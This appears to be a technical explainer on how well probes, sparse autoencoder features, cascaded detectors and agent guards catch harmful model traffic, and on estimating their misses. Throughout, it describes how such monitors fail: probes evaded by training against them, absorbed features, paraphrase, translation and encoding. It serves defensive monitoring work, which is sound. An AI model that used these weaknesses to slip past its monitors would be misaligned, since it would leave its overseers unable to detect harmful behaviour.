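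After the update, the tester compares the old probe at its old threshold with a probe refitted on the new activations, using texts that neither probe has trained on. The tester also needs to measure the behaviour directly, for example by having people read a sample of the model's answers to harmful requests. If the old probe flags fewer cases, the other two results help to explain why:

| Refitted probe | Unwanted behaviour | Likely explanation |
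|---|---|---|
| Separates the classes well | Continues | The signal has moved, and the old probe is missing real cases |
| Separates the classes well | Has become rarer | The update may have improved the model, but the old probe still needs its recall checked |
| Separates the classes poorly | Continues | The signal may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a linear probe can't read |

Developers should keep some probes out of the model's training. Once a model has been trained to lower a probe's score, a low score is no longer independent evidence that the behaviour has gone. Choosing between versions of a model by their probe scores also weakens this evidence, though less so. The reserved probes should use different data and layers from the probes used to train the model, because a model trained to score low on one probe may also score low on a near-copy of it.

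Refitting a probe shows that a classifier can separate the labelled examples, but not that the model uses the same information when it acts. If the model misbehaves only in situations the tester hasn't thought of, those situations will be missing from both the training and the test data, and the refitted probe may miss them as the old one did.

The tester cannot learn why the signal moved by refitting the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning and training designed to evade the old probe can both turn the concept's direction away from that probe, and a refitted probe may work almost perfectly in either case. To tell them apart, the tester needs a record of how the developer trained the model, including the data and whether any probe's score influenced the training.

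## Using a sparse autoencoder feature instead of a trained probe

Training a probe takes labelled examples, and the probe may learn surface cues from them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions in a model's activations without any labels. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

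Each direction *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, together with its strength *f*<sub>*i*</sub>, is a feature. Training favours accurate sums that use few features, so almost all the strengths are zero for any one activation. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is a collection of SAEs for Qwen models. Its SAEs for Qwen3-8B have about 64,000 features each and use at most 50 or 100 of them per activation. Researchers label a feature by reading texts on which it fires, meaning that its strength is above zero. If those texts are all harmful requests, the feature seems usable as a harm detector without training a probe.

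The SAE calculates a feature's strength much as a linear probe calculates its score, but sets the result to zero if it falls below a cut-off.

### What a label leaves out

Suppose a feature fires on 200 of 1,000 harmful requests and on no harmless text. Someone who reads the 20 texts on which it fires most strongly will see only harmful requests. The feature's precision, the share of flagged texts that contain the concept, is 100%. Its recall, the share of texts containing the concept that it flags, is only 20%, but the reader can't learn about the 800 misses from those 20 texts.

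A label can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with the public label "web development instructions". Texts written to match that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to the programming language Dart. An operator who trusted the label would miss most web development instructions.

### How one feature absorbs another

A feature can miss some examples of a concept even when its label looks accurate. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known, in *A is for Absorption*. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a feature fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" fired instead.

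A simplified example shows why training produces this gap. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation records whether a word starts with S, and the second records whether the word is "short". An SAE could represent these with two separate features, or it could let the specific feature absorb the general one:

| Word | Activation | Separate: "starts with S" | Separate: "short" | Absorbed: "starts with S" | Absorbed: "short" |
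|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| short | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. With separate features, the SAE needs both to rebuild the activation for "short", as (1, 0) + (0, 1).
2. If the direction of the "short" feature changes to (1, 1), that feature can rebuild the activation alone.
3. The "starts with S" feature now has to stay at zero on "short", or the sum would be wrong. It can do this by subtracting the second coordinate from the first.
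4. The reconstruction is still perfect and uses one feature instead of two, so training prefers it.

Changing the threshold can't fix the absorbed feature, because "short" and "dog" both score 0. The activation for "short" hasn't changed, and a linear probe that reads the first coordinate still classifies all three words correctly. Absorption is therefore an example of measuring along the wrong direction.

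Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's feature for the general one stopped firing wherever the specific one was present. Similarly, a "harmful request" feature might not fire on requests about a particular poison if that poison has its own feature.

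### Measuring absorption

The "short" feature might have fired without affecting the spelling. To test this, Chanin and colleagues set its strength to zero and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct first letter over the others. Removing this feature affected that preference far more than removing any other feature. When they first removed the part of the feature that pointed along a trained "starts with S" probe, removing the rest had no significant effect, which shows that the feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

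They turned this into a general measure:

1. Find the feature, or the few features, that best predict a given first letter.
2. List the words on which none of these features fires but a trained probe correctly detects the letter.
3. For each word, estimate how much the model's preference for the correct letter would fall if each active feature were removed.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one feature matters far more than any other and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

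The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words on which the probe correctly detects the letter. The cosine requirement is weak because activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, so about one random direction in nine would pass. The rate therefore depends mostly on the removal test. It also leaves out words where several features share the absorbed role or where the main feature fires weakly, so Chanin and colleagues consider it an underestimate.

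They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, and more of it in SAEs with more features or fewer active at a time. Across the Gemma SAEs, the best single features never matched the trained probes' average F1. SAEs with few active features tended to have features with high precision but low recall, and increasing the number of active features mostly raised recall and lowered precision.

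The measure needs a trained probe as its reference, so it can't reveal words that both the SAE feature and the probe miss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features, which lets researchers calculate each SAE feature's precision and recall directly. They can't do this for real models, because the true features aren't known.

### Feature sensitivity

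First letters are an unusual concept, and most features have no labelled test set. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a test that needs neither labels nor a description of the feature:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, ten of them the strongest cases.
2. Ask a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten new texts that resemble them.
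3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the feature's sensitivity, the share of new texts on which it fires.

In an SAE with about a million features, most features scored well. But of 1,347 that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't seem to be the cause. Human readers who didn't know each text's source compared the features' original passages with 62 texts that had failed to activate them. The readers rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine passages.

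Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages cover only features that fired often enough to test and still fired on shortened passages. These criteria excluded 51% of the features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the larger ones, so the averages omit most rare features, which probably include many that would be useful for monitoring.

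A high sensitivity score is also limited evidence that a feature rarely misses its labelled concept. If a feature fires on all ten texts, its true miss rate on such texts could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The new texts also resemble the passages on which the feature already fires, so sensitivity measures recall for whatever the feature detects, which may be narrower than its label. For example, the Dart feature could score 1 and still miss every request about other programming languages.

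### Paraphrases and added context

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity by checking whether features still fired after the original texts were paraphrased. It studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the *k* highest-scoring features for each activation, and grouped features by how often they fire. On GPT-2, common features, which fire on at least half of all activations, nearly always still fired after a paraphrase. Rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, still fired 65% of the time in a small SAE and 58.5% of the time in a larger one with a higher *k*.

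Huang and colleagues varied *k*, the number of active features, separately from the total number of features and traced the loss of sensitivity to *k*. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the total number of features made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with lower sensitivity in larger SAEs and higher sensitivity when more features were active.

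The choice of test texts may explain part of this conflict. Tian and colleagues mostly imitated the passages that activate a feature most strongly, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, including the weak ones that a high *k* includes. Paraphrasing is much more likely to remove weak activations. It switched off 94.1% of the features closest to the cut-off but only 0.6% of those farthest above it. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text before applying the SAE, so a monitor that reads single tokens could get different results.

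They then changed the training so that features active on a text stay ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare GPT-2 features from 0.467 to 0.555. The same change raised sensitivity by 1.7 points on a Qwen model but lowered it by 0.8 points on a Gemma model, so it does not yet help every model. Even on GPT-2, the rare features missed more than 40% of paraphrases after the change.

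Text added around a request may matter more than small edits to the request itself. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and tested 27 SAEs. In all 27, irrelevant context and formatting wrappers changed the features more consistently than small edits to words or punctuation.

Mei and Ma also trained linear classifiers on the features of two models to recognise harmful prompts, and looked for prompts that the classifiers got right as written but wrong in at least two of ten altered forms. The distance between a prompt's original score and the threshold predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.863 on one model and 0.901 on the other. Adding the shifts caused by up to 20 unstable features, measured on five other altered forms, raised this to 0.935 and 0.958. A tester could use such shifts to find prompts at risk. They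 didn't run a probe on the raw activations, so their results don't show whether features are more easily disturbed than probes.

### Comparisons with trained probes

Training a classifier on many features at once is a fairer use of an SAE, because the other features can make up for gaps in any one of them. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic did this for prompts related to biological weapons. On prompts translated into other languages or written in encodings, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a probe on raw activations. The raw-activation probe did slightly better on a dataset described as "human" rather than synthetic. The researchers presented the work as preliminary. They had also trained some of their SAEs on extra biology text, which improved the features for most of the test sets.

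Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, repeated the comparison on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They found that the result depends on how the competing probe pools its tokens:

| Feature classifier | Competing probes | Datasets where features won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

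In 2024, Bricken and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with raw activations, max-pooling both by taking each dimension's highest value across tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling works poorly for raw activations, so the 2024 raw-activation probe may have been a weak baseline. They could not check this directly because they did not have Anthropic's dataset. That dataset may also be one of the minority on which features outperform raw activations.

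On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. One feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected that phrase with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translations, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE features detect harmful intent. Their unfamiliar test set came from different datasets than the training data. It included harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless tasks built around harmful text, such as listing synonyms for its key words. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999. The best single features couldn't fit even the training data well. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they were distinctly worse than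 the probe on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

Part of the loss occurs before anyone chooses a feature. Training a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The SAE had evidently discarded some information the probe needed, and a test on familiar data would have revealed little of this loss.

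All three comparisons report AUROC rather than recall at a strict threshold. The probe's AUROC of 0.999 may not hold for closely matched requests like those in *The Entanglement Wall*.

Results from 2026 haven't changed the overall picture. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), classifiers predicted when GPT-2 would fail at working out which person a sentence refers to. The AUROC was 0.839 with one feature, 0.927 with 100 features and 0.929 with the raw activations. *Qwen-Scope* reports stronger results for detecting toxic text with a rule that flags a text if any of up to ten chosen features fires on any token. Its best F1 in English was above 0.90, but flagging every text in that balanced test would give 0.67, and the Qwen Team did not compare the rule with a trained probe. Features chosen using English text worked well on Russian and French but much less well on Arabic,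 Chinese and especially Amharic.

The weakness may lie in how an SAE calculates its features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests SAEs and linear probes on new combinations of familiar concepts and finds that both can fail. Sparse coding, which searches for the best set of features separately for each activation, succeeded in the same toy example, but it takes more computation than a single pass through an SAE.

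### When a feature is worth using

Having few labelled examples is not a strong reason to prefer features. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the training data from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no average gain from adding feature classifiers at any size. A feature is more useful when there are no labels at all, for instance when an auditor notices an unexpected behaviour and wants to find more examples of it. The texts it flags can then help train a probe, although they will leave out whatever the feature misses.

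Features can also help researchers find flaws in training data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that a question-mark feature separated their harmful and harmless prompts, because only the harmless ones included questions. They corrected this before training their probe, so the SAE may have contributed to the probe's success. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE, by running a trained probe over a large text collection and reading the passages that scored highest.

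Some loss of recall may be acceptable if an operator needs to explain each alarm, because a feature can link the alarm to a token and a readable description. The amount of computation depends on the type of SAE. If each feature has its own fixed threshold, computing one feature takes about as much work as running a linear probe. A TopK SAE has to score every feature to determine whether the chosen one is among the top *k*.

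Before relying on a feature, the operator has to measure its recall on labelled texts selected without using that feature. The operator also has to report recall separately for each specific kind of case, because absorption can make a feature miss one kind every time.

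## Adding a second detector and checking what passes

A cascade uses the probe's score for clear cases and sends doubtful ones to a slower detector, usually a language model that reads the text. This can recover many of the probe's misses, but not harmful texts that the probe scores very low.

### How the probe limits the cascade's recall

A cascade has two thresholds instead of one:

1. If the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the text passes.
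2. If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the text.
3. If the score falls in the band between them, the second detector decides.

The recall of the whole system is

recall = *H* + *B* · *r*,

where *H* is the share of harmful texts above the upper threshold, *B* is the share in the band, and *r* is the second detector's recall on the harmful texts in the band. Since *r* can't exceed 1, recall can't exceed *H* + *B*. If rewording puts 25% of harmful texts below the lower threshold, recall can't exceed 75%, however good the second detector is.

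This can happen in the earlier worked example, where a paraphrase lowers the mean harmful score from 4 to 2 and leaves harmless scores unchanged. Suppose the lower threshold is 1.33 and the upper one is 3, so that the second detector reads about 9% of harmless texts:

| Harmful texts | Original | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold | 84% | 16% |
| In the band | 15.5% | 59% |
| Below the lower threshold | 0.4% | 25% |
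| Recall if the second detector catches 90% of those it reads | 98% | 69% |
| Recall if it catches all of them | 99.6% | 75% |

With a single threshold of 2.33, the probe alone missed 63% of the paraphrased texts. The cascade missed 31%, and a perfect second detector would lower that only to 25%.

Moving the lower threshold to 0.33 would help more, because only 5% of the paraphrased harmful texts score below that. With the probe alone, that threshold flagged 37% of harmless texts. In a cascade, most of those texts go to the second detector, which has to process about four times as many as before. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless texts it processes, the system's false-positive rate rises only from about 0.2% to 0.5%.

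Like the false-positive rate, the amount of escalated traffic would reveal a fall in all scores, but not a fall in harmful scores alone.

### A probe followed by Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built a cascade from their selected probe and a prompted Gemini model. On their weighted measure of error, the probe alone had an error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone 2.04%. When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash, its error was lower than either. Even a version that cost about one fiftieth as much to run as Flash had a lower error than Flash.

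Using Flash more often than that raised the error again. Flash is worse than the probe on some kinds of text, so it can replace a correct decision with a wrong one. For instance, it flagged 14% of the short hard negatives, compared with 6.7% for the probe. Cascades with Flash also did better than those with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most of the settings that Kramár and colleagues compared. They also chose the best share of consultations using the test results, which makes the best setting look slightly better than it is.

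A lower weighted error doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses, because the measure gives ten times as much weight to false positives on ordinary traffic as to misses. Rewording remains a particular concern because the probe alone missed 42% of the harmful requests rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. The cascade's overall error doesn't show how many of these stories scored below the lower threshold and so would never reach Flash.

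### Combining the two scores

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the *Constitutional Classifiers* study, describes a different kind of cascade that Anthropic uses. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the user's request and the model's answer so far. The system then decides whether to flag the exchange from a weighted average of the two scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The limit on recall still applies, because exchanges that stay below the probe's threshold never reach the classifier.

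To test the combination, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction from a model. They set every detector to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then counted the attempts that produced a harmful answer without being flagged. The probe let through about 1.4%, nearly as few as the Haiku classifier. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores did substantially better than either detector alone, while averaging the scores of two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. The researchers chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights worked almost as well, so this choice probably explains little of the result.

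They also paid people to look for attacks that worked on many questions at once. The table counts an attack as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions:

| System | Attempts | Serious attacks found | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
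| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe sent only about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier, so the system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run one text classifier on everything. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the last system were as vulnerable as the first, and attempts were independent, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious attack. The comparison on the 7,000 exchanges is better evidence that the combination detects more.

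### Whether both detectors miss the same cases

A second detector helps most when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two detectors have miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, both read every text, and the system flags a text if either one does. The share of harmful texts that the system misses is

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*m*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>)*m*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>2</sub>)),

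where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each detector misses 10%, the system misses 1% when the misses are independent, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when both detectors miss exactly the same texts.

In a cascade, correlated misses lower *r*, the second detector's recall in the band. A text that is hard for the probe may well be hard for the language model too. If *r* were 70% instead of 90% in the worked example, recall on the paraphrased texts would fall from 69% to 57%. So the second detector's recall on a general test set is a poor substitute for its recall on the texts it will actually receive.

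Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. All three detectors were trained on similar data, so the difference may come from their inputs. This is consistent with the larger gain from adding a probe, but it is indirect evidence about misses because the correlation measures how similarly the detectors ranked all the attempts. Two detectors can rank most attempts differently and still give low scores to the same few harmful ones.

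Counting shared misses is more direct. Suppose that among 200 harmful texts the probe misses 40 and the language model misses 20. If the misses were independent, both would miss about 4 of the same texts. If both miss 15, the language model catches only 25 of the probe's 40 misses, or 63%, despite an overall recall of 90%. The tester should count shared misses separately for each kind of change, because the number can vary a lot between them. In the tests on Gemini, the probe missed more of the requests rewritten as stories than Flash did, but Flash missed 9% of those disguised with publicly known tricks, compared with 2% for the probe.

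Some changes, such as burying a request in a long document, can affect both kinds of detector. Combining them may help more with encoded messages, if the model being probed can read a cipher that the second detector can't.

### Text-reading guards under paraphrase and translation

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured how much wording and language affect guards, which are detectors that read text and classify each action of an AI agent as safe or unsafe before the agent takes it. They took 1,220 labelled steps, 352 of them unsafe, from tasks that began with one of 58 user requests. They translated the requests into five languages and left the agent's earlier steps, the proposed action and the label unchanged. For comparison, they reworded the requests in English in six ways, including typos, a terse style and a paraphrase by a person.

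The table shows recall on the original requests for six of the 19 guards, and the change in percentage points after translation:

| Guard | Original recall | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron (8B) | 41.2% | −0.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −3.1 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | −3.1 | −4.5 | −4.3 | −3.7 | −7.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4% | +0.6 | +0.6 | −1.1 | −3.1 | +1.4 |
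| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 0 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After translation, only guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters had statistically significant losses of recall. Guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps. Nemotron 3.5 30B's false-positive rate, for example, rose by 4.7 points in German and 5.0 in Amharic. Rewording in English had less effect, and only one guard, gpt-oss-120b, had a significant loss of recall, which was 1.3 points when the request was terse.

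The average effect can be small even when the effect on a particular request is large. One guard blocked 12% of the steps that followed an English request for a hotel in Paris, and 92% of the same steps when the request was in Turkish. The effects were measured on only 58 requests, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Nobody on the team could read the Swahili or Amharic translations.

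These results probably understate how much translation would weaken the second detector in a cascade that screens users' requests. In this test, a guard could still recognise an unsafe action from the action itself and the agent's earlier steps, but a detector screening requests would have to find the harm in the translated request alone.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's perfect stability illustrates this. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger withheld the request, the model gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons on the original wording. It evidently didn't need the request to judge these steps, so its stability is weak evidence of how well it detects harm in Amharic.

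An operator who chooses a small second detector to save money may therefore get one that loses recall in the same languages as the probe. One remedy is to skip the probe for languages in which it has tested badly and send those requests straight to the second detector. The probe then no longer limits recall in those languages, but this is worthwhile only if the second detector has tested well on harmful requests in them.

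### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic

The only way to estimate misses in use directly is to review a random sample of the traffic that the system did not flag. If the operator reviews a share *q* of this traffic and finds *k* harmful items, the estimated number of misses is *k*/*q*. Tests on prepared texts measure the miss rate only for the kinds of text that someone thought to include. User complaints and incidents can reveal individual misses, but not how many others there were.

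According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI tunes its probes for high recall and further reviews a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines OpenAI's monitoring.

Even a 5% sample finds few misses when harmful items are rare. Suppose a million items pass unflagged and one in 10,000 is harmful, so the system has missed 100. The sample would contain 50,000 items, about five of them harmful, and a reviewer with 80% recall would find four on average.

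If a 5% sample contains five misses, the estimated total is 5/0.05 = 100, with a 95% confidence interval of about 32 to 233. If the system correctly flagged another 300 harmful items in the same period, its estimated recall is 300/400, or 75%, with a range of 56% to 90%. Finding no misses in the sample would show only that there were probably fewer than about 60 in total.

A longer review narrows the range. If a million unflagged items arrive every day, 20 days of review would turn up about 100 misses, enough to estimate their number to within roughly 20%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. But the estimate describes a single system only if the model, the probe and the thresholds don't change during the review.

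The reviewer's errors can also distort the estimate. If a language model reviews the 50,000 items and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it adds about 50 false alarms to the five real misses. Counting all 55 would give an estimate of 1,100 misses, eleven times the true number, so people have to check every flagged item. They should also read some of the items the reviewer passed, because a reviewer that tends to miss the same items as the probe would find few of the probe's misses and make the probe look better than it is.

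An operator can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling high-scoring items at a higher rate. Suppose 80 of the 100 misses are among the 100,000 unflagged items with the highest scores. The operator reviews 30,000 of these and 20,000 of the other 900,000, then estimates the total by dividing the number of misses found in each group by that group's sampling rate and adding the results. The expected number of misses found rises from 5 to about 24, but the standard error of the estimated total falls only from 44 to 33. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 20 low-scoring misses, because the sample will often include none of them.

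Sampling only high-scoring texts would leave out the probe's low-scoring misses, including texts that paraphrase or translation has pushed far below the threshold. The operator therefore has to keep reviewing some low-scoring texts, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

A cascade misses a harmful item when the probe scores it below the lower threshold, or when the probe sends it to the second detector and that detector clears it. Sampling these two groups of passed items separately shows where most misses occur. If most are below the threshold, the operator needs to lower it or improve the probe, but if most were cleared by the second detector, that detector needs to be improved.
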